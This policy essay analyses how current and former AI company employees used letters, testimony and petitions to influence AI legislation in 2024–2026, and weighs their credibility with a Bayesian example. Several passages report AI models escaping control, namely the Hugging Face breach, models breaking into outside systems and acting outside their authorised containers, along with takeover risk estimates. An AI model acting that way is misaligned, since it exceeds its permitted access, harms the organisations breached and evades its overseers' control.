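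Finally, the people who write a company's safety framework may have little to do with its lobbying. The SB 3444 episode supports this explanation, since OpenAI's global affairs team backed the bill and the company disowned the shield after other employees complained. In September, Lehane cited an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a reason for stronger rules, which suggests research and lobbying had moved closer together. But separate departments cannot explain why OpenAI's leaders contradicted themselves. Altman asked senators for regulation in 2023, and was still chief executive when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 3444. Brockman helped run OpenAI's day-to-day security while paying for a super PAC that campaigned against state AI laws.

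## Letters, testimony and petitions since 2024

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote as former employees of one company about one bill. Since then, insiders have also addressed courts, Congress, attorneys general and a city council. Many still worked for the companies in question, and in one case two employers endorsed what their staff had signed.

| Date | Who spoke | To whom | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
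| September 2024 | At least 113 current and former AI company employees | Governor Newsom | His signature on SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Saunders and three other former insiders | A US Senate subcommittee | Outside oversight and protection for whistleblowers |
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees | A federal judge | Permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit |
| April 2025 | More than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A halt to OpenAI's restructuring |
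| December 2025 | Ten organisations and seven individuals, three of them former OpenAI employees | The leaders of Congress | No preemption of state AI laws |
| July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies | The US government | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary |
| October 2026 | Three former researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | New York City Council | Greater oversight of AI companies |

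### Former staff before the Senate, a court and two attorneys general

In September 2024, while Newsom was still considering SB 1047, Saunders testified to a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim was relevant to the bill's requirement that developers secure their models against theft, and his letter to California's leaders had contained few inside facts of this kind. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, testified at the same hearing.

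The two actions of April 2025 concerned OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control of its business arm. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. It also needed approval from the attorney general of California, who oversees the state's charities, and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

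Twelve former OpenAI employees first asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the motion for them. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. Former staff know what OpenAI told its recruits, and that knowledge does not go out of date as knowledge of its models does, but it is less useful for deciding whether the law forbade the restructuring.

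On 23 April, five of the twelve (Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry) signed an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". Four other former OpenAI researchers also signed, along with outside experts such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The signatories argued that OpenAI's nonprofit owed a legal duty to its beneficiaries, the public, and that giving up control of the technology would violate that duty. They added that the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public, because that power came from their authority over the charity. They asked the two officials to halt the restructuring, demand more information from OpenAI and make sure the nonprofit stayed in control. As evidence, they cited OpenAI's own 2023 statements about the importance of these safeguards.

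OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. It compared this structure to those of xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". OpenAI did not say whether the nonprofit would keep control, which was the point in dispute. The group behind the letter answered that none of its former OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic. Todor Markov, one of the twelve behind the court brief, did work there, so OpenAI's spokesperson may have confused the two groups.

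On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The former employees were only one of several sources of pressure. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked for the restructuring to stop, and Musk was still suing.

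### The letter to Congress against preemption

Hilton, Kokotajlo and Markov also signed a letter of 2 December 2025 to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Most of the other signatories were organisations that support whistleblowers, including Transparency International U.S., which published the letter. The signatories did not criticise any AI company by name for its lobbying, but OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state rules.

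The signatories argued that preemption would harm whistleblowers in three ways:

1. State AI laws set safety standards, and these standards define what an employee can report. If Congress cancelled the laws, the standards would go too.
2. Many states protect people who report violations of the law, and 47 states limit an employer's power to dismiss someone for reporting a breach of state public policy. These protections would remain on the books but would have no AI rules to apply to.
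3. California's SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic risk even when a company has broken no law. Preemption would remove that protection altogether.

They supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but opposed any deal that offered it in exchange for preemption. Their objection has merit, because the act covers violations of federal law but not state law. If Congress preempted the state rules without adding federal ones, whistleblowers would have to rely mainly on the act's clause about dangers.

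The third step of the argument is weaker than the first two. SB 53 protects only a small group of employees who make such reports, and New York's broader protection comes from a general employment law, which Congress might leave alone even if it overrode state AI laws. The signatories also overreached when they wrote that legal protection for OpenAI's employees "might have saved Adam's life". Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The signatories cited reports that the company's systems had detected warning signs, but did not identify an employee who had known about them and wanted to speak.

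They also claimed that the companies demanding preemption had "consistently opposed federal legislation". But OpenAI had supported three federal bills in 2024, none of them strict. By late summer 2026, Congress had passed neither a preemption law nor the whistleblower bill.

### Employees who supported SB 1047

At least 113 current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote to Newsom in September 2024 in support of SB 1047. They said they were writing in a personal capacity. Anyone who signed while working at OpenAI, Google or Meta contradicted their employer, since all three companies had criticised the bill in letters to California officials. Anthropic's employees risked less, because their company had already told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

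The signatories argued that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. People who build and test models are well placed to judge this. Their view was a better response to critics who thought the bill impractical than to OpenAI, which objected mainly to state-level regulation. Newsom vetoed the bill about three weeks later.

### OpenAI staff and their company's politics

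In the spring of 2026, OpenAI employees complained to the company's global affairs team about its links to Leading the Future, the super PAC funded partly by Brockman, and about some of its positions on legislation. The company's support for the Illinois bill with the liability shield had disappointed them. One employee told Transformer that staff had a tense meeting in May with Lehane, the head of global affairs, and pressed him to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

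Shortly afterwards, OpenAI published its statement distancing itself from Leading the Future. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was pleased that employees could now show congressional staff a post saying that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. His remark suggests that some employees were already talking to Congress, or expected to.

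The meeting is among the clearest signs that employees can influence a frontier AI company's political conduct without resigning. These employees did so without a formal channel for complaints about lobbying. But the account of the meeting comes from one unnamed employee.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current OpenAI employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies. Its founders created it partly to counter Leading the Future.

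Most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000. Wolfe and two colleagues, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to a super PAC backing Alex Bores's campaign for Congress, and $28,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable.

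Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of the $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future's main super PAC. But in Bores's own race, other groups favouring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million to support him, while Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to oppose him, and he still narrowly lost.

Leading the Future denied opposing all regulation and said it supported federal rules. Altman did not respond publicly to the employees' donations. Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, said the donations suggested that OpenAI employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". That may be true, although people willing to be named in public filings are probably among the most confident.

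### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that AI companies might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also argued that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Stan reported that they did not ask for an immediate pause or slowdown.

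A copy of the list saved on launch day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows where the 1,134 signatories worked:

| Employer | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, made that evening, of the share of each company's employees who had signed. It was about 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. These figures are approximate because they use staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people were unusually well represented among the signatories, who included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The main company missing was xAI.

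OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI at some point if progress became fast enough, and Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed. Altman had also said after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signatories were therefore not dissenting from their employer's position. Even so, 267 signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have worried about their managers, and others may have wanted to keep their names off a public list.

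The petition's ambiguous wording made such wide support possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". He said a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could mean fixing today's security failures or preventing machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because people could sign without sharing the same view of the danger. More than a thousand employees wanted the option of a slowdown, but the signatures don't show how many thought one was already necessary.

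By October, the US government had not agreed to the request for an international effort. In late September, President Trump repeated that the United States and China would compete on AI rather than work together, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Trump also signed an agreement with AI companies that month on voluntary safety steps, but it largely left them to police themselves.

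### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He explained his decision on 8 September in seven posts on X, which had 169 million views within five days.

Jacob Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. In a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose moderate language for the press but expressed fear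 in private. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reprinted the post and asked whether he could have done more good by staying to argue his case inside Anthropic.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific safety failure. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about the future because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He had also noticed what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead.

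Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined only in July. According to a headline on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he spent three years at "the lab", but most of those years were at OpenAI. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to criticise its rival. That motive doesn't fit his posts well, though, because he was at least as critical of OpenAI.

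#### The response from Anthropic and its staff

Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence that was clearly on track. Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking only for himself and wrote that more senior employees of AI developers tended to be more concerned.

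These replies strengthened Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believed. A researcher who had spent a few months at Anthropic could have misjudged his colleagues, but two team leaders were in a better position to know. The replies do not make the danger more certain, because Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can yet test against events.

Anthropic said in an official statement to CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo. Amodei was less guarded on 13 September, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations.

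#### Lawmakers and the question of political contacts

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported a broader reaction in Congress than after earlier warnings from AI company staff. Most of the lawmakers calling for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he was preparing legislation on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

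Coxon did not prompt all of this activity. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while", and paddo wrote that Sanders was already drafting his. Coxon did give them a prominent occasion to talk about their bills.

Critics asked whether political campaigners had helped arrange the publicity. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three AI policy accounts shared his posts within 15 minutes. This looks like a press embargo, in which a newspaper receives a story early and agrees when to publish it. Some critics also suggested that he had ties to groups that fund AI safety advocacy, a claim paddo considered weaker but unanswered. The timing of the posts does not establish that a campaign group paid Coxon or wrote his statement, though evidence of either would damage his credibility.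 The strongest support for what he said came from Anthropic staff, who had no obvious reason to help a campaign against their employer.

#### How far Coxon opposed Anthropic's policy

Coxon and Anthropic were closer on legislation than the publicity suggested. Anthropic had supported SB 53 in California and SB 315 in Illinois, and Coxon did not criticise its position on any bill in the posts. He and Amodei had both signed "Pacing the Frontier". His main complaint was about the company's conduct, which he said was helping to drive a race it considered dangerous.

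Coxon and Amodei disagreed more clearly over what should happen next. Coxon wrote that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei argued in an essay published on 12 September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They also differed over who should decide. Coxon thought the final stage of AI development should not start "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). paddo read Amodei's plan as leaving Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

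The resignation therefore counts as policy dissent only in a loose sense. Sanders's bill would be a better test, because a pause on AI development is close to the ban Coxon said might be needed. If Coxon asked senators to pass the bill and Anthropic asked them not to, he would be doing what Saunders and Kokotajlo did in 2024.

### Testimony to the New York City Council

Coxon took his case to legislators four weeks after resigning. On 5 October, all 51 members of the New York City Council met to question former researchers and company representatives while considering 10 bills on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help former employees because they can tell a displeased company that the law required them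 to testify.

Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer reviewed it very carefully. This second claim is easier to check, because the council could ask each company how many of its code changes a person reads before they take effect. Coxon had also left recently enough for his own experience to be relevant.

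Kokotajlo said that the companies' ability to detect misaligned AI was poor and getting worse. He gave the example of the Hugging Face breach, saying "it took days for OpenAI to find out". OpenAI's published timeline supports him, but he had left the company more than two years before the breach, so on this point he was interpreting public information. When China came up, he argued that the United States should not let its own companies endanger people just because China might later do the same.

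Turner gave the most detailed account of an internal objection. He said he had tried to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the material. Google had declined to comment to Bloomberg before the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

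OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after the council warned that it could subpoena them. Meta had agreed earlier. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the former xAI, did not attend despite a subpoena, and council speaker Julie Menin planned to go to court over its absence.

The company representatives did not reject regulation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local governments. Menin then asked the representatives to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know, and said that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance would be equally unacceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Meta's Shane Cahill did not have a precise figure either.

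Menin was a little unfair to Dwyer, since there is no reliable way to calculate such a number. Turner's estimate of "roughly one in three" for an AI takeover and Hubinger's 10% were both personal judgements. Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. The council could use that commitment later, and a member could reasonably ask to see the case for OpenAI's next model.

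The hearing did not decide whether the bills would pass. One, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers who report a violation by an AI company part of any fine the city recovers from it. Others would require outside validation of some AI systems before their use in the city, or let people sue developers for certain harms. Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

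### What former and current staff can say, risk and know

Former employees generally speak more freely about their old company, but how much criticism a company tolerates can matter as much as whether the critic still works there. The SB 1047 signatories and Marks stressed that they were speaking for themselves, and the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" avoided blaming any company. But Hubinger, a current employee of Anthropic, made one of the most damaging admissions about it when he said that it had no plan clearly on track.

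Current and former employees also face different risks. Current employees can lose their salary and any unvested equity. Coxon gave up unvested equity by leaving early, although he kept his OpenAI equity. Former employees have to worry more about contracts, access to share sales and what a future employer will hear about them. Both groups' risks can change over time. In July 2026, OpenAI employees could openly fund a campaign against their president's super PAC. By October, staff were afraid to speak, according to the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired.

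Current staff know what is happening now, and many of them speaking together can show that a worry is common. Former staff usually speak in small groups, and the same people often reappear. Kokotajlo took part in the 2024 letter on SB 1047, the court brief, the letter to the attorneys general, the letter to Congress and the council hearing. Hilton signed three of these. So legislators who hear from former OpenAI employees five times may be hearing mostly from the same few people.

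Many insiders are former employees of one AI company and current employees of another. Markov signed the letter to Congress as an individual who had worked at OpenAI, and "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. Daniel Ziegler, who helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter after leaving OpenAI, also signed the petition as an Anthropic employee. People who move between companies can compare how each one handles safety, as Coxon did. They may also have a financial interest in a competitor of the company they criticise, so legislators who receive their letters should know both their current and former employers.

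## How much weight such letters deserve and what they have changed

A legislator who receives a letter from a former employee often has one from the company too, and rarely has the staff to settle a technical dispute between them. Members of Congress were divided over Coxon's warning. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that within three days dozens had called for urgent action. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

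### Reasons to believe the writer

A former employee may know things that no outsider can, such as how executives answered a warning or whether anyone reads the code that an AI writes. This advantage is greatest on questions about what the company does and much smaller on questions about who should regulate it.

Some writers have also taken a serious financial risk to speak. Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when he believed that this could cost him his equity. Someone who was only pretending to be worried would have little reason to do that. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker stood to lose money by making them. Taking such a risk shows that the writer believes the charge, but the writer could still be wrong.

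### Reasons for doubt and the replies to them

People who think their employer is reckless are more likely to resign and write than people who think it is careful, so a letter is a poor guide to what most staff believe. Legislators can partly correct for this by listening to people who stayed, such as Hubinger and Marks at Anthropic. Self-selection matters less when the writer makes a factual claim, such as Poulson's description of a censorship blacklist, because whether the claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it.

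A former employee's knowledge of an AI company's models also goes out of date quickly, though their knowledge of how its executives treat deadlines stays useful for longer. A legislator can ask when the writer last saw what the letter describes.

A dismissed employee may want revenge, but if legislators ignored everyone with a grievance, a company could discredit any critic by firing them. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Coxon all resigned. When a critic was fired, as Aschenbrenner was, documents are better evidence than the critic's memory.

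Some writers now work for organisations that may attract more money and attention if AI seems dangerous. Kokotajlo, for instance, works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. He refused OpenAI's terms before he had that job, so the job does not explain his views. Writers also have a financial reason to side with AI companies, because few advocacy groups could match what those companies pay their engineers.

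Criticism is usually more credible when the writer still owns shares in their former employer, since a strict law could reduce the shares' value. The exception is when the writer attacks one of that company's competitors or supports a rule that would mainly burden a competitor. Legislators can ask writers to disclose what they hold.

Claims are hardest to weigh when the evidence is confidential. A writer may be unable to produce the document that would prove a charge, or may be using confidentiality to hide a weak one. Asking the company does not always help. In a letter to Anthropic about its models' cybersecurity incidents, Casar (2026) called the company's first reply "insufficient". He complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or addressed how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. A company may have good security reasons for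 withholding records, but it then has little right to complain that its critics offer no proof. A committee with subpoena power could examine the records in a closed session.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 500 people have left an AI company, and a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is hiding serious safety failures. Two of the 500 would accuse the company whatever the facts. If the failures are real, ten more are willing to accuse it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

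The legislator starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the legislator multiplies these odds by the ratio of the chance of seeing the evidence if the charge is true to the chance of seeing it if the charge is false. If the legislator learns only that a former employee has written, the ratio is 1, because two people would have written in either case, so the estimate stays at 20%.

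Now suppose that writing means giving up a large sum, and that each willing person has a one in ten chance of doing so. If the charge is false, two people are willing, and the chance that at least one writes is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the charge is true, twelve are willing, and the chance is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The second chance is about 3.8 times the first, which raises the odds that the charge is true to 0.94 and the estimated probability to 49%.

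| What the legislator learns | Chance of this if the charge is true | Chance of this if it is false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee has written | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| A former employee has written at a large personal cost | 72% | 19% | 49% |
| Twelve former employees have signed | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Only two have written, and the others had reason to be afraid | 60% | 100% | 13% |

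The result for twelve signatures depends heavily on the 5% figure, which allows for friends persuading one another of something false. Suppose instead that the other 498 people each decided alone, with a 2% chance of signing if the charge was true and a 0.2% chance if it was false. It would then be over a million times more likely for at least ten of them to sign if the charge was true than if it was false. Legislators should not rely on that number, because former colleagues talk to each other. Separate accounts from people who worked on different teams deserve more weight than the same number of signatures on one letter.

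The result for personal cost assumes that the two people who would write regardless of the facts are as reluctant to lose money as everyone else. If they would write however much money they lost, the legislator learns nothing from the sacrifice and the estimate goes back to 20%.

The last row covers the silence of the other ten former employees. If they risked nothing by writing, all ten would have written about a real failure, so their silence would clear the company. But if fear of losing equity gives each of them a 95% chance of staying quiet about a real failure, there is a 60% chance that all ten stay quiet. Contracts that forbid criticism can therefore hurt an innocent company, because its former employees' silence is then only weak evidence in its favour.

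### Research on whistleblowing in other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. It used news reports, about 800 per case, to identify who first brought each fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Because the study counted only whoever started the exposure, it credited Enron's to The Wall Street Journal's Texas edition rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. It may also have missed employees who secretly tipped off a journalist.

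Insiders appear more important in a larger and more recent set of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries that the association's members had investigated. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), 43% of the frauds came to light through a tip. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. But these were mostly cases of people cheating the organisation they worked for, with a median loss of $104,000, and an employer has much more reason to welcome a report of that kind than one about its own conduct.

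Retaliation is common, though estimates vary with the method. Dyck and colleagues studied large public scandals. Among the employees they could name, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023) covered ordinary workplaces, using an online panel of 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation. The 82% and 46% figures both rely on what employees said about their employers' motives, and some of these employees might have lost their jobs anyway.

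Money seems to encourage reporting more than legal protection does. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for other differences between the industries. They found no evidence that the protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. These findings support the New York City bill that would give AI whistleblowers part of any fine, although a fine would have to be large for their share to match the $46.7 million that successful claimants in the study received on average.

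Earlier research by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that retaliation starts within three weeks of a report and often continues for a year or more. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would cover the start of that period but could miss later punishment.

### When the danger is a forecast

These studies start with frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so they show how frauds come to light but not how often accusers are right. Legislators therefore cannot take a success rate from them and apply it to AI.

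Fraud also leaves records, so an investigator can compare a false invoice with a bank statement, but nobody can audit Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction. Such a forecast can look wrong for years and still be right, and if precautions prevent the disaster, it is hard to tell whether the warning was needed. Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of recovered money is also hard to apply here, because nobody has lost any money yet.

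The distinction between forecasts and claims about the present weakens when a forecast rests on such claims. Platformer complained in 2024 that people who signed letters about AI risk failed to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions. By 2026 some of those connections were easier to see. The breach of Hugging Face supports the claim that a company in a hurry may run a dangerous test without enough monitoring, though it does not show that AI will escape human control for good.

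A legislator can act on the narrower claim without accepting the forecast. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, guaranteed access for independent auditors, and binding standards for high-risk tests inside companies. All three would be useful even if the chance of extinction were far below Hubinger's estimate, since models have already broken into other organisations' systems. A pause on AI development would cost much more, and the case for it depends more heavily on the forecast.

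### Whether the state bills moved towards the writers' requests

The outcomes in California and Illinois were mixed, and each has several possible explanations.

| Bill | What insiders wanted | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Newsom's signature | Newsom vetoed it | Newsom was already wary of overregulation, and companies and members of Congress opposed the bill |
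| SB 53 | No letter on this bill, but earlier letters had sought published safety rules and whistleblower protection | Newsom signed a lighter law that included both | Advice from Newsom's experts, Wiener's persistence, Anthropic's support and fewer demands on companies |
| SB 3444 | Current OpenAI staff objected to their company's position | OpenAI disowned the liability shield and the bill stalled | Outside critics and Anthropic also objected, and experts had expected the bill to fail |

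The best evidence that insiders changed the text of a bill is from June 2024, before OpenAI had taken a public position on SB 1047. Shortly after the "Right to Warn" letter, an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protection, and a narrower form of that protection became law in SB 53.

The evidence that the August 2024 letter changed anything is much weaker. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill Saunders and Kokotajlo supported, and his later choices followed the advice of his expert group. In Illinois, the influential insiders still worked at OpenAI and put pressure on the company from within, so the case is better evidence about internal objection than about letters from former staff.

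### How the federal bills stalled

Former employees Kokotajlo, Sastry and Turner joined 20 organisations in a letter to the Senate dated 16 September 2026 and published by ARI. The letter made a specific request and cited that summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Drafts of a law and a voluntary agreement were then in progress.

| Request to the Senate | Draft Senate bill | Accord between companies and the White House |
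|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by the government | A legal duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks, and a government power to block unsafe ones | Voluntary commitments |
| Mandatory independent audits | Negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests | External auditors, chosen under a voluntary commitment |
| No weakening of strong state laws | Would override state AI laws | Cannot override state laws |

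Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill. Terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others would have let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

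At most, Coxon sped up legislative work that the summer's incidents had already made urgent. Two days after his resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. But Cruz had already scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, then cancelled it to work on child safety. Sanders (2026) had also written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August, blaming them for losing control of their models.

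The bills then stalled for lack of time and agreement. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it by objecting (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

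On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also requested unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). That day Cruz and Klobuchar also said that their talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, and neither bill came to an ordinary vote, so the objections do not show that a majority opposed either bill.

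Part of the delay is due to lack of time. Solender noted on 11 September that the House had only four working days left before the November election. President Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked it to the lack of consensus.

Company lobbying may also have mattered, at least in the executive branch. The Chinese news report *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程* (李, 2026) describes a letter from Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren to Trump administration officials. They said that a May 2026 draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, but that the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The senators relied on press reports and were asking for the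 records, so they had not established that the objections caused the change. If the senators are right, private meetings with executives had more effect on policy that spring than any public letter.

The accord came on the day the Senate talks stalled. Lau and colleagues reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei and Altman had also pledged to slow development, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. In response, subscribers to the companies' chatbots brought a proposed class action alleging that the slowdown broke antitrust law. Voluntary promises can therefore expose companies to a legal risk that a statute might remove.

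These pledges brought the companies closer to what some insiders had asked for. Coxon's resignation came four days before Amodei's essay and probably had some effect on its timing. But Carson pointed out that Amodei had cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason to slow down, and both companies had disclosed further incidents of their own.

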